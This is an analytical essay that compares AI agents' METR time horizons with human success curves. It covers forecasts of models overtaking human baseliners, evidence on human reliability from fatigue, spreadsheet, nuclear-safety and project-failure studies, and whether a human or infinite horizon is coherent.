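Most of that difference comes from how the measure works. If every model had GPT-5's slope of 0.58, each doubling of the 50% horizon would produce 2.9 doublings of the crossing point. With the horizon doubling every 6.8 months, the crossing point would double about every 2.3 months, even though models would not be catching up with people any faster than the horizon trend implies. The remaining difference, between 2.3 and 1.9 months, would need another cause, such as curves getting flatter.

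Steady doubling would never take models past people at every length, because the crossing point would always be finite. The author therefore also fitted a hyperbola:

$$t = \frac{A}{(T_c - T)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the crossing point, $T$ is the date, and $A$, $T_c$ and $k$ are fitted constants. The crossing point grows without limit as the date approaches $T_c$. This would happen if models' slopes kept falling until they matched people's.

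The fit put $T_c$ at 2 September 2026. Assuming that people complete 50% of 16-hour tasks moved the date to 28 December 2026, and assuming 80% moved it to 16 April 2027. The 50% assumption cut Opus 4.5's crossing point by a factor of billions but delayed the forecast by only about four months.

A standard comparison that penalizes extra parameters gave the hyperbola 99% of the weight and steady doubling 1%, but the author found that this result depended heavily on choices such as leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 as unreliable. For METR's 50% horizon, the same comparison favored steady doubling by 55% to 45%. Extending the trend in OpenAI models' slopes, instead of the trend in crossing points, gave a date of around 2029.

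### Objections to the forecast

One commenter objected that the slopes showed no consistent trend. The commenter listed the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for several models; a higher ratio means a flatter curve. The ratio was 5.5 for GPT-4, 4.4 for o3, 5.2 for GPT-5, 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 7.1 for Grok 4, 8.5 for a version of DeepSeek R1 and 10.6 for Opus 4.5.

The author replied that the curves did get flatter in a regression on OpenAI's models, with a p-value of about 0.04, and argued for a one-sided test. Across all companies, however, the trend was statistically significant only with Opus 4.5 included. The evidence is therefore quite fragile, because it depends on the model with the most unusual slope.

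The same commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from unexpectedly poor performance on tasks well below its horizon. This is probably the best objection in the thread, because failing more short tasks flattens a model's curve, which can raise the crossing point even though the model has got worse. The author accepted that Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, but pointed out that it was still more reliable than the baseliners.

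Later statistical work also supports the skeptics. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that giving every AI model the same slope predicted held-out results better than giving each its own slope on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that many of the differences between the models' slopes are noise, though it doesn't prove that the true slopes are identical. The jump to 444 billion minutes came almost entirely from a difference in slope. If the models shared a slope steeper than people's, the crossing point would grow quickly but stay finite.

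Another objection was that the analysis had to be wrong somewhere, because Claude plainly wasn't a superhuman programmer. The author hadn't claimed that Claude was superhuman, and thought it had roughly caught up with METR's existing baseliners and that better-paid engineers might well do better.

### How the forecast turned out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated its time horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.37. That is slightly flatter than the human slope, so on those figures Opus 4.6 was ahead of the baseliners at every practical task length, more than six months before the forecast date.

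METR corrected its fitting method in March, which made the curves steeper and lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to about 12 hours. The human and AI curves may therefore cross, but only at very long tasks. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours (the bottom of its confidence interval) and its slope were as steep as GPT-5's, they would cross at about 50 hours, while the longest tasks in METR's suite at the time took about 30 hours.

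Other possible corrections don't change this result much. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench. Correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower leading models' horizons by about another 30%, though METR couldn't rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%. Reductions of 40% and 30% together would still leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 5 hours, three times the human horizon.

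The forecast was therefore right, and early, for the task lengths that METR could test. There are no results for people or models on tasks of several years or more, so the claim that models lead at *every* length can't be checked.

This check mixes two sets of tasks. The human curve comes from METR's original suite, while the Opus 4.6 figures come from the expanded one, for which METR hasn't published a human curve. Nobody appears to have updated the crossing-point comparison since Opus 4.5 was added. In a November reanalysis, ErnestScribbler examined how human failures affect AI horizons but did not calculate new crossing points.

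The last column below is a rough update for a model with a horizon of one 40-hour week, which Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. It uses GPT-5's slope because none is available for GPT-6 Astra. The author calculated the forecast dates and the first two crossing points for Opus 4.5, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Forecast date for models to lead at every length | Crossing point for Opus 4.5 | Crossing point for a model with a one-week horizon |
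|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's curve) | 2 September 2026 | 444 billion minutes | about 9 working years |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 28 December 2026 | 36 minutes | 83 hours |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 16 April 2027 | about 6 minutes | about 6 hours |

The newer model would have a higher success rate than people on tasks of up to about two working weeks if people complete half of 16-hour tasks, but only on tasks of up to about six hours if they complete 80% of them.

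### Why this doesn't settle the comparison with motivated experts

Recent models are clearly more reliable on METR's software tasks than METR's baseliners were, and the gap in horizons is now too large for any of the corrections above to close. But those baseliners had a financial reason to drop slow tasks, and many may have been working outside their fields. Beating their average success rate is therefore a much weaker achievement than beating a specialist who is paid to finish.

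The earlier example of two groups, with half-lives of 30 minutes and 10 hours, shows how different those standards can be. On 4.5-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 would succeed 51% of the time, compared with 36% on METR's human curve and 73% for the stronger group. The model would therefore beat the human average but still be a poor replacement for people suited to the work.

Nobody knows which row of the last table describes motivated specialists. The 80% row is plausible, since METR's contractors probably succeeded in about 62% of their HCAST attempts despite the pay scheme, although most of those tasks were much shorter than 16 hours.

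Testing this on eight-hour tasks would be cheaper. A model with a one-week horizon and GPT-5's slope should complete about 79% of them. METR could give such tasks to people who work in the relevant field, pay them mainly for finishing, and let them continue well past eight hours. A 90% completion rate would mean people were still ahead of the model at that length, while 60% would mean they were behind it even with better incentives.

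## How reliable people are over long shifts and long projects

If people were allowed to work well past eight hours, they might tire and make more mistakes. Psychologists and safety researchers have studied fatigue for decades, and others have studied how often large projects fail. Fatigue and project failure are separate questions, because longer tasks fail more often even if the chance of failing in each hour stays constant. Fatigue would make the success rate fall faster as tasks get longer.

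### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a plain white face one step per second, and people had to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 moves. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

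Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly until the end, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review. A half-hour break restored performance completely. An encouraging telephone call also sharply improved performance, but warning people that a dangerous period was coming had no effect.

Later experiments confirmed that the decline starts quickly and suggested that it soon levels off. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the loss was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. He thought the data were poor, however, because none of the studies met his original standards and most gave people very little practice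 before the test.

People may miss more signals as a shift goes on because they have become worse at telling signals from the background, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists use false alarms to separate the two explanations. Suppose someone starts by catching 80% of signals and raising a false alarm on 5% of non-signals, and an hour later catches 70% and raises a false alarm on 2.5%. The standard measure of sensitivity is about 2.5 both times, so this person misses 50% more signals only because they have become more cautious.

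Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity falls as well. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues. Sensitivity fell in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71 (the drop from the first part of a session to the last, divided by a measure of the variation in scores). Critics reply that false alarms are too rare in most of these studies to estimate sensitivity well, and that people may simply stop looking at the display for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decline as an open problem.

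Much of this may not apply to programming. When Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, performance declined little or not at all, although people missed signals throughout. But when Jerison used three displays, performance dropped from the first signal onward. Unlike someone staring at a clock, a programmer can choose what to look at and can see an error message when the code breaks. Vigilance experiments also can't provide a point on a human success curve, because they involve no finished product that could pass or fail.

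### Accidents by hours on shift

Injury records cover whole working days. Folkard and Tucker, in *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003), concluded that safety declines with hours on duty, over successive night shifts and between rest breaks. Folkard and Lombardi, in *Modeling the Impact of the Components of Long Work Hours on Injuries* (2006), then estimated the size of these declines. They combined four sets of accident data, all corrected to some extent for how many people were at work in each hour. The data included 160,000 injuries in Sweden and more than 1.2 million in Germany.

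They estimated that the average hourly risk is 13% higher on a 10-hour shift than on an 8-hour shift, and 27.5% higher on a 12-hour shift. The last hours must be much worse than these averages, since the first eight are the same in each case. Working backwards gives:

| Part of the shift | Average hourly risk (first eight hours = 1) |
|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 8 | 1.00 |
| Hours 9 and 10 | 1.65 |
| Hours 11 and 12 | 2.00 |

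Risk hardly changed with shift length between four and nine hours. It was slightly higher from the second to the fifth hour, and nobody has properly explained why.

*Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021) is a stricter review that found weaker evidence. The reviewers screened about 10,000 studies and kept 22. People who worked more than 12 hours a day had 24% more incidents than those who worked up to eight (95% confidence interval 11% to 40%), but that estimate comes from the three studies that the reviewers considered less prone to bias. They found no increase for working more than eight hours (relative risk 0.93, interval 0.72 to 1.19). They rate the certainty of both results as low, and note that earlier reviews relied largely on the same original studies, some of which lacked peer review or statistical analysis. The two papers'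 results are fairly similar for 12-hour days and differ mainly for the ninth and tenth hours.

Injury reports are also an imperfect record of mistakes. At one engineering company, Folkard and Lombardi learned that the number of injuries reported during the day depended on which nurse was on duty.

To see what fatigue might do to a success curve, suppose that a person completes half of all eight-hour tasks in one sitting, and that the risk of a mistake that makes the task fail rises as injury risk does. At a constant hazard rate, the person would complete 35% of 12-hour tasks, but the extra risk in the last four hours lowers that to 27%. Fatigue makes the curve steeper, so it can't explain why METR's human curve is so flat. METR's eight-hour limit is about where injury risk starts to climb.

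Breaks further reduce the effect of fatigue. In an engineering plant with a break after every two hours of work, injury risk doubled over each two-hour stretch, and the rise looked the same in all three stretches. Over four successive day shifts, Folkard and Lombardi estimate that injury risk is 2%, 7% and 17% higher on the second, third and fourth days than on the first, although the individual studies were inconsistent. If the rate of task failure rose by the same amounts, someone who would otherwise complete half of all 32-hour tasks would complete about 48% of them over four days.

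The injury data don't provide a point on the success curve either, because they count accidents per hour rather than completed tasks. They suggest that reliability declines slowly, if at all, during a normal working day, and faster somewhere between the ninth and twelfth hours.

### Spreadsheets and errors that accumulate

Small mistakes add up even without fatigue. In a spreadsheet, for example, one wrong formula can spoil the final figure. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averaged 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and found errors in about 3.9% of cells. Error rates were similar in four large collections of software inspections, at 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) puts the usual spreadsheet error rate at 1–5% of cells.

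If each of $n$ cells has the same independent chance $q$ of an error, the chance that all of them are correct is

$$p = (1-q)^n$$

With an error rate of 2%, 100 cells are all correct only 13% of the time:

| Error rate per cell | 25 cells all correct | 100 cells all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 60% | 13% |
| 3.9% | 37% | 2% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.6% |

This is a constant hazard rate per cell rather than per hour. The half-life is about 34 cells at a 2% error rate and 17 cells at 3.9%.

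The formula works reasonably well for small spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists four groups who worked on a deliberately simple exercise about building a wall. Their error rates were 1.1% to 2.2% per cell, and 24% to 42% of their spreadsheets contained at least one error. If the errors were independent, those results would imply spreadsheets of about 19 to 26 cells. Most spreadsheets in the experiments Panko lists had 25 to 50 cells, so the formula is about right or a little too pessimistic.

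The assumption that errors are independent is less accurate for large spreadsheets, because people copy formulas. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average. If 100 cells consist of ten formulas, each copied ten times, and each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong, the whole spreadsheet has an 82% chance of being correct, compared with 13% if errors in the 100 cells were independent. Panko counts a mistake once, in the cell where it began, so the calculation should use the number of original formulas instead of the number of cells.

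Panko's 2016 paper reports errors in 94% of 85 real spreadsheets that auditors inspected closely. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) notes that significant errors are very common, but that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets. The human success rate could therefore be about 6% if every cell has to be right, or about 95% if a spreadsheet passes whenever it has no show stoppers.

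The risk also varies greatly with the work. *Kale* (2026) tested people on spreadsheet operations that its authors had identified as risky. For four of the five risks, people using Google Sheets made the relevant error 30% to 83% of the time. This is 8 to 21 times the average error rate per cell, although the two rates count different things.

The laboratory studies come closer than anything else here to giving points on a human success curve, because each exercise has a known answer and the researchers can score every attempt. But they measure an exercise's size in cells, so a curve in METR's sense would also need the working times of the people who got everything right. That curve would probably have quite a different shape from METR's, which falls much more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts.

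One likely reason is that a programmer can run the code and see it fail, while a faulty spreadsheet usually produces a plausible number. In one of Panko's experiments, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one. Where people get so little warning of their errors, the evidence supports a steady decline in success as the work gets larger.

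### Crediting people for checking their work

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other dangerous sites use methods called human reliability analysis to estimate how often staff will make mistakes, because they can't wait for enough accidents to measure the rate directly.

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set it out for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst divides a job into steps and gives each one an error probability from a table, such as the chance of selecting the wrong control on a panel. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for working conditions. According to the multipliers that Panko reproduces from a later edition, moderately high stress makes errors on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions 5 times as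 likely for skilled people and 10 times as likely for novices. Very low stress doubles the error rate.

A job with ten independent steps and a 1% chance of error in each goes perfectly 90% of the time. Under moderately high stress, skilled people would have a 5% chance of error per step, and the job would go perfectly 60% of the time.

The analyst also gives credit for recovery, which means noticing and correcting an error before it does any harm. Panko's review of nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants found that people inspecting a spreadsheet catch about 60% of the errors. Applied to the earlier example of 100 cells with a 2% error rate, that gives:

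| Checking | Errors left per cell | All 100 cells correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| One person, who catches 60% | 0.8% | 45% |
| A second person, who catches 60% of the rest | 0.32% | 73% |
| A second person, who catches only 30% of the rest | 0.56% | 57% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because errors that one person overlooks tend to be hard for others to see. In one experiment with experienced developers, three of the 14 errors were found by fewer than 10% of participants. Analysts call this tendency dependence. In its guidance for SPAR-H, a related method, the NRC (the US nuclear regulator) tells analysts to account for dependence after adjusting the error probability for conditions.

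Working together from the start may help more than checking afterwards. In Panko's table of experiments, students who built a spreadsheet alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, and groups of three made them in 1.0%. At least one error appeared in 86% of the spreadsheets built alone and 27% of those built by groups, although there were only 15 groups.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use because it rates a whole task at once. It gives a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill an average failure probability of 0.16, according to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*. Time pressure can multiply this by up to 11, giving 1.76, and the method treats any result above 1 as certain failure.

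At a failure probability of 0.16, a person would complete four such tasks in a row about half the time, if the tasks were independent and nobody could repair a failure. This doesn't establish a time horizon, because HEART assigns a complex task the same starting probability whether it takes 20 minutes or 20 hours. THERP predicts success rates from steps and HEART predicts them from task categories, without measuring them. Any decline with length comes from multiplying the probabilities, not from observing people do longer jobs.

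### Why software projects don't give a slope

Companies run projects that take months or years, and many of them fail. Lars Mieritz of the research company Gartner surveyed such failures in 2012. According to the summary of his results in *Gartner Survey Shows Why Projects Fail* (2018), companies that want fewer failures should keep their projects short and small, and Mieritz classed projects with budgets below $350,000 as small.

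Even these small projects can be much longer than METR's tasks. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts, $350,000 pays for about 2,900 hours of work, nearly 100 times the length of the longest tasks in METR's 2025 suite. Other samples include far larger projects. Of the 214 European projects in BCS's *A study in project failure*, only 24% cost less than €1 million, and 41% cost between €10 million and €20 million.

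The most widely quoted failure rates for software projects come from the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, a market research firm. *Project Failure* repeats figures showing that 16.2% of projects finished on time and within budget, 52.7% finished late, over budget and with fewer features than promised, and 31.1% were cancelled. The success rate is therefore 16% if success means delivering everything as promised, and 69% if it includes every project that was finished.

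This choice is probably behind much of the dispute over Standish's numbers. *How many of your IT projects fail?* (Vinson, 2007) contrasts a 2006 Standish survey that suggested a 67% failure rate with a study by Sauer, Gemino and Reich that reported a 67% success rate. The two would be compatible if about a third of projects met every target and another third finished late or over budget, which Standish counted as failures and the other study counted as successes. The people who do the work don't necessarily share Standish's standard of on time, on budget and to specification. *2008 IT Project Success Rates Survey Results* (Ambler, 2008) found from 279 responses that they don't really define success that way.

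El Emam and Koru surveyed IT departments around the world in 2005 and 2007 for *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008). They concluded that the software crisis is perhaps exaggerated and most projects deliver, but that the combined rate of cancelled and poorly performing projects is still high for an applied discipline. This overall rate can't show how failure changes with project size. El Emam also studied project size in a separate sample of 232 projects, described in ESJ's *Study finds quality improvement projects have lower failure rate* (2005), but all of those projects had been completed, so the sample can't show whether companies cancel large projects more often.

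Cancelling a project is sometimes the right decision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had spent $49 million on a new licensing system when it learned that the project would cost $175 million. If $175 million was the total cost, finishing would have cost another $126 million. Even if its programmers could have finished the system, stopping was sensible unless the system would be worth at least that much. Krigsman adds in *5 Reasons to Kill IT Projects* that a project's original goals can become obsolete when the business's needs change. METR's baseliners also had reasons to stop that had little to do with ability, but their tasks stayed the same while they worked.

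Changing the goals can also save a project. A team that drops its three hardest features may deliver on time and count as a success, while a baseliner who left out three required features would fail. Teams can also replace people who leave, so a project can continue even though a programmer with a 20% chance of leaving each year has only a 51% chance of staying for three years.

A project's size is usually measured by its planned budget, whereas a METR task's length is the time that successful people took. Suppose a company plans a project for 1,000 hours and cancels it after 3,000. A table of planned sizes would count this as a small project that failed, even though 3,000 hours weren't enough to finish it. Many overruns like this would make small projects look riskier than they are and shrink the apparent difference in risk between small and large ones.

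Project records are therefore hard to compare with METR's human curve. For a task of 2,900 hours, the curve predicts a success rate of about 1.6%, while Standish's figures imply that 69% of projects deliver something. This gap of more than 40 times doesn't show that people are more reliable on bigger jobs, because the projects had teams, flexible deadlines and goals that could shrink. Larger projects may well fail more often, as Gartner's advice assumes, but these surveys don't establish a rate of decline per doubling of working time.

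### Doctoral degrees

A doctorate looks like a better source of data, because one person does most of the work and examiners decide whether it passes. Universities can also record what share of an entering class has graduated after each year.

Suppose 100 students start a doctorate. After six years, 40 have graduated. After ten years, 60 have graduated, 30 have left and 10 are still enrolled. Real completion tables have the same structure. Like an experiment that varies the time budget, these tables don't show whether people would finish a shorter doctorate more often.

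The class provides at most one data point. If the graduates typically needed six years, at 2,000 hours a year, the task's length would be 12,000 hours. The success rate would be between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the ten students still enrolled graduate. METR's human curve predicts a success rate of about 0.8% at that length.

The difference arises because students and their supervisors fit the task to the student. They choose a topic they think the student can finish, and they can narrow or replace it when an experiment doesn't work. Some of the 30 who left may have been capable of finishing but took a good job instead.

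Measuring how success changes with project length would require degrees of several lengths. A researcher could compare fields, but their students also differ in funding, supervision and job prospects, any of which could affect how many finish. Completion rates by year therefore can't show whether, or how steeply, human success declines with length.

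## Whether a human-level horizon is a coherent idea

Better data on experts, long shifts or large projects would help only if people can have a time horizon at all. There is doubt about this because people's own working times define the scale, so measuring people on it looks circular.

The objection has five steps:

1. A task's length is the time that people who succeeded at it typically took.
2. Somebody has therefore completed every task that has a measured length.
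3. So people can complete tasks of every length on the scale.
4. A time horizon is the length at which the success rate falls to 50%.
5. People's success rate never falls that far, so they have no time horizon, or an infinite one.

The fact that somebody completed each task does not show that people complete at least half of their attempts, just as every marathon has a winner although a typical entrant almost never wins. The people whose times set a task's length may not be the people whose success rate is in question.

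### Holding out one worker

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan each attempt ten tasks at each of five lengths, working alone. The lengths come only from the times of Ana, Ben and Cara. The table gives the number of tasks that each person completed, out of ten:

| Task length | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Average of all four | Ana, Ben or Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 95% | 10 |
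| 2 hours | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 85% | 10 |
| 4 hours | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 68% | 10 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 50% | 10 |
| 16 hours | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 30% | 10 |

Dan completes half of the 4-hour tasks, so his time horizon is 4 hours. This result is not circular, because his times did not affect the task lengths and he could have completed all of the tasks or none of them.

The answer depends on the reference population. The average worker has a horizon of 8 hours, and Ana, the best worker, has one of 16 hours. The last column treats Ana, Ben and Cara as a team that succeeds whenever one of them does. The team's success rate is always 100%, because its members' times set the task lengths, so a task that all three failed would have no length and couldn't appear in the table. The objection therefore holds for this team, but not for Dan, or for a second team whose times didn't set the lengths.

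Ana's horizon is less reliable than Dan's because her own times helped set the task lengths. If the lengths came only from Ben and Cara, the five 16-hour tasks that Ana completed would have no length, since neither of the others finished them. Only the five she failed would remain, and her success rate at 16 hours would drop from 50% to zero. To test an outstanding worker fairly, an experimenter needs a separate group to time the tasks, including people who can complete the hardest ones.

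METR's human curve has a milder version of the same problem, because the same baseliners set the task lengths and produced the success rates. Suppose people have a 20% chance of completing each task in a set, and four people attempt each one. If the analysis includes only tasks that at least one of the four completed, the recorded success rate will be about 34%. When the true chance is 50%, the recorded rate will be about 53%. The overlap would therefore hardly change a human horizon, but it could make people look noticeably better than they are on long, difficult tasks.

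### Whose hours, and whose success rate

The scale also depends on which people set the task lengths. Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability. If so, a less able person takes the same multiple of a more able person's time on every task. A task that METR lists as two hours might have been listed as one hour or four if METR had hired different people.

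If Ana works twice as fast as the typical person in her group, and only her times set the task lengths, every length in the table is halved. Dan's horizon becomes 2 hours, the average worker's 4 and Ana's 8, although nobody's performance has changed. Ana's horizon is still four times Dan's. Changing whose times set the lengths changes the horizons in hours but preserves the ratios between them, as long as the difference in speed is about the same on every task.

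Kwa and colleagues think the baseliners METR timed are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. But the baseliners also know much less about each project than an employee would, which makes tasks look longer. On AXRP, Rein explained that METR wants people who would naturally do this kind of work, because timing a random person would reveal little about real jobs.

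Rein was more doubtful about using success rates to measure difficulty. He argued that a success proves someone can do the task in a certain time, whereas a failure may only show that METR chose the wrong person. He also expected success rates to depend heavily on the exact mix of people. Filan suggested that completion times would depend on it just as much, but Rein wasn't sure. The only human data an AI horizon needs is completion times, but a human horizon also needs human success rates, which are the less trustworthy measurement if Rein is right.

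*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical post from 2025, argues that a good measure of how capable AI agents are should also help to describe differences between people, and that it is hard to see how a time horizon could describe what was unusual about Isaac Newton or James Watt. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard.

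This is a good objection to treating hours as a universal unit of difficulty, since each of those lengths comes from one success and the two jobs have almost nothing in common. It is much weaker against a horizon for a defined set of tasks. The difference between Ana and Dan is clear in the table because both attempted the same tasks and somebody else could check the results. A horizon only requires time to predict success fairly well, not to be the same thing as difficulty.

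METR applies a version of this condition to AI. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if human time barely predicts whether models succeed, because a horizon would then not be meaningful. Human success in METR's data falls with task length, so the human data meet this condition at least loosely.

### How school tests put people and questions on one scale

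Psychologists and exam boards solved a very similar problem decades ago. They want to know how able the students are and how hard the questions are, but their only evidence is who answered which questions correctly. They estimate both at once with a set of statistical methods called item response theory.

In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each person has an ability $\theta$ and each question has a difficulty $\delta$, and

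$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \theta - \delta$$

where $p$ is the person's chance of answering correctly. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If the question is one unit easier, the chance rises to 73%, and if it is one unit harder, it falls to 27%. A person's ability is therefore the difficulty of the questions that they would get right half the time. This is the same idea as a time horizon, but without the hours.

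Exams are accepted as meaningful even though students' answers determine how hard the questions are rated, partly because wrong answers count. If only 10% of students solve a problem, the statistical model gives it a high difficulty. METR's method would give it the typical time of that 10%, which could be quite short. The circularity objection is strong because METR's task lengths ignore failures and so don't reflect how many people fail.

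Kwa and colleagues took the idea of a 50% point from item response theory but simplified the rest. They set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the human time instead of estimating it from test-takers' results, so an agent's ability is measured directly in minutes or hours. They also calculate each agent's horizon separately, whereas in a standard item response model a new set of test-takers can change the difficulties and hence everyone's scores. This simpler method requires human time to be a good stand-in for difficulty.

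People and tasks can be placed on a common scale only if the tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, apart from chance. If web developers find task A easy and task B hard, and security specialists find the reverse, no single difficulty score can describe either task. People must also attempt overlapping sets of tasks. Otherwise, a low success rate could mean either that the task was hard or that the people who tried it were less able. The Rasch model also requires that a given increase in ability raise the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. More elaborate models relax this requirement but need more data.

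METR's main obstacle would be a lack of data. According to Lewis, a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of people. A typical METR task has about four human attempts. If two of the four succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 93%, which barely narrows down the task's difficulty.

Putting people and AI systems on the same scale is harder still, because the order of difficulty may differ between them. Kwa and colleagues used repairs to METR's own code as test tasks, one of which involved writing simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outside contractor 93 minutes, while three AI models from 2024 never completed it in about 30 runs. Those models are long out of date, but the example shows how much a task's difficulty can depend on who or what attempts it. Lewis expects that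 people's results on AI benchmarks, or AI systems' results on IQ tests, would still reveal something about general ability, but much less.

### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

The October 2026 paper by Fithian and Drew Nguyen applies item response theory to METR's AI results. Their more elaborate model estimates a separate difficulty for each task from the successes and failures of the 26 AI systems. It also fits a smooth curve relating difficulty to the time humans take, while allowing individual tasks and families of similar tasks to be harder or easier than expected for their length.

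This curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Suppose the difficulty is 0 for typical 3-minute tasks, 0.2 for 30-minute tasks and 2 for 5-hour tasks. These figures are invented, but the real pattern is similar. An AI system whose ability rises from 0 to 0.2 gets a horizon ten times as long. For another tenfold increase, its ability has to rise by 1.8, nine times as much.

The human 80% horizon is about 8 minutes, and GPT-5's is 25 minutes, about three times as long. Both fall in a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems, so the ratio is a poor measure of how far apart people and GPT-5 are. The 50% horizons lie above this range, so the problem affects them less.

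In its March note on modeling choices, METR wrote that it had not yet thoroughly explored models that let a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human time. It guessed that using them probably wouldn't move horizons outside their published confidence intervals. Fithian and Nguyen found that the estimates changed substantially for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside those intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

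They also tried plotting each system's ability score without converting it to time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the new time horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore work better as general ability scores, with hours as a convenient label, than as literal task lengths. People could also be given such a score if enough of them attempted the same tasks, and it wouldn't depend on how long anyone took.

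Fithian and Nguyen list five questions to ask about a scale like this one:

- Do the tasks represent the real work that the scale is supposed to describe?
- Do one ability score and one difficulty score capture most of what determines success?
- Does human time have a clear meaning, is it the same for every task, and is the measurement good?
- Does human time predict difficulty?
- Does a given increase in human time mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

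They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. Prediction works well overall on METR's tasks, with the flat stretch as the main exception. But most of the dispute over a human horizon is about the first three questions. Human time is least likely to have one clear meaning when different people supply the times for different tasks, some times are estimates, and failures don't count.

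There is also some evidence that one ability score isn't enough to predict which tasks an agent will complete. A curve that uses only task length predicts that an AI agent's repeated runs at a task will all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time, but in METR's data this happens 83% of the time. Part of the gap comes from tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length. To explain the rest, a statistical model also has to allow for agents being good at some tasks and bad at others in ways that a single difficulty score can't account for. Specialized human professionals probably differ from one another in this way even more than AI models do.

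### An infinite horizon for machines

Kwa and colleagues apply reasoning much like the circularity objection to AI. Suppose an AGI can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 80%. Because every length on the scale belongs to a task that some expert can do, the system's success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any length, so its 80% horizon is infinite. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because steady doubling never reaches infinity. They add that an infinite horizon wouldn't make the system all-powerful, only able to do work that takes people arbitrarily long.

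The argument is valid, but its premise is much stronger than "as good as people". An AI system with the same success rate as METR's baseliners at every task length would also have a horizon of about 1.5 hours. To have an infinite horizon, it would need to keep succeeding on long tasks where those people mostly fail.

One reply is that any constant risk of an irreparable error keeps the horizon finite. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of ruining its task, its 50% horizon is 693 hours, or about four working months. If the risk is one in a million per hour, the horizon is almost 350 working years, which is finite but not different from infinity in any way that matters in practice.

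The risk doesn't have to stay constant, however. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing on the first day of any task, and the risk halves with each further day it reaches. As tasks get longer, its success rate levels off at about 65%, so its 50% horizon is infinite and its 80% horizon is one day. An agent that makes mistakes can have an infinite horizon, but only if its risk falls fast enough. METR's fitted curve for people also implies a falling risk, but it falls too slowly, so their success rate still approaches zero on very long tasks.

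Another reply is that people may not complete half of the hardest tasks that take a month or more. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years. Under METR's rule, the length of the task would be seven years, even though generations of skilled mathematicians had failed at it. If 1% of serious human attempts at problems like this succeed, an AI system that solved half of them would far outperform human mathematicians and still have a finite horizon of about seven years. So a system can surpass people at everything they do without having an infinite horizon.

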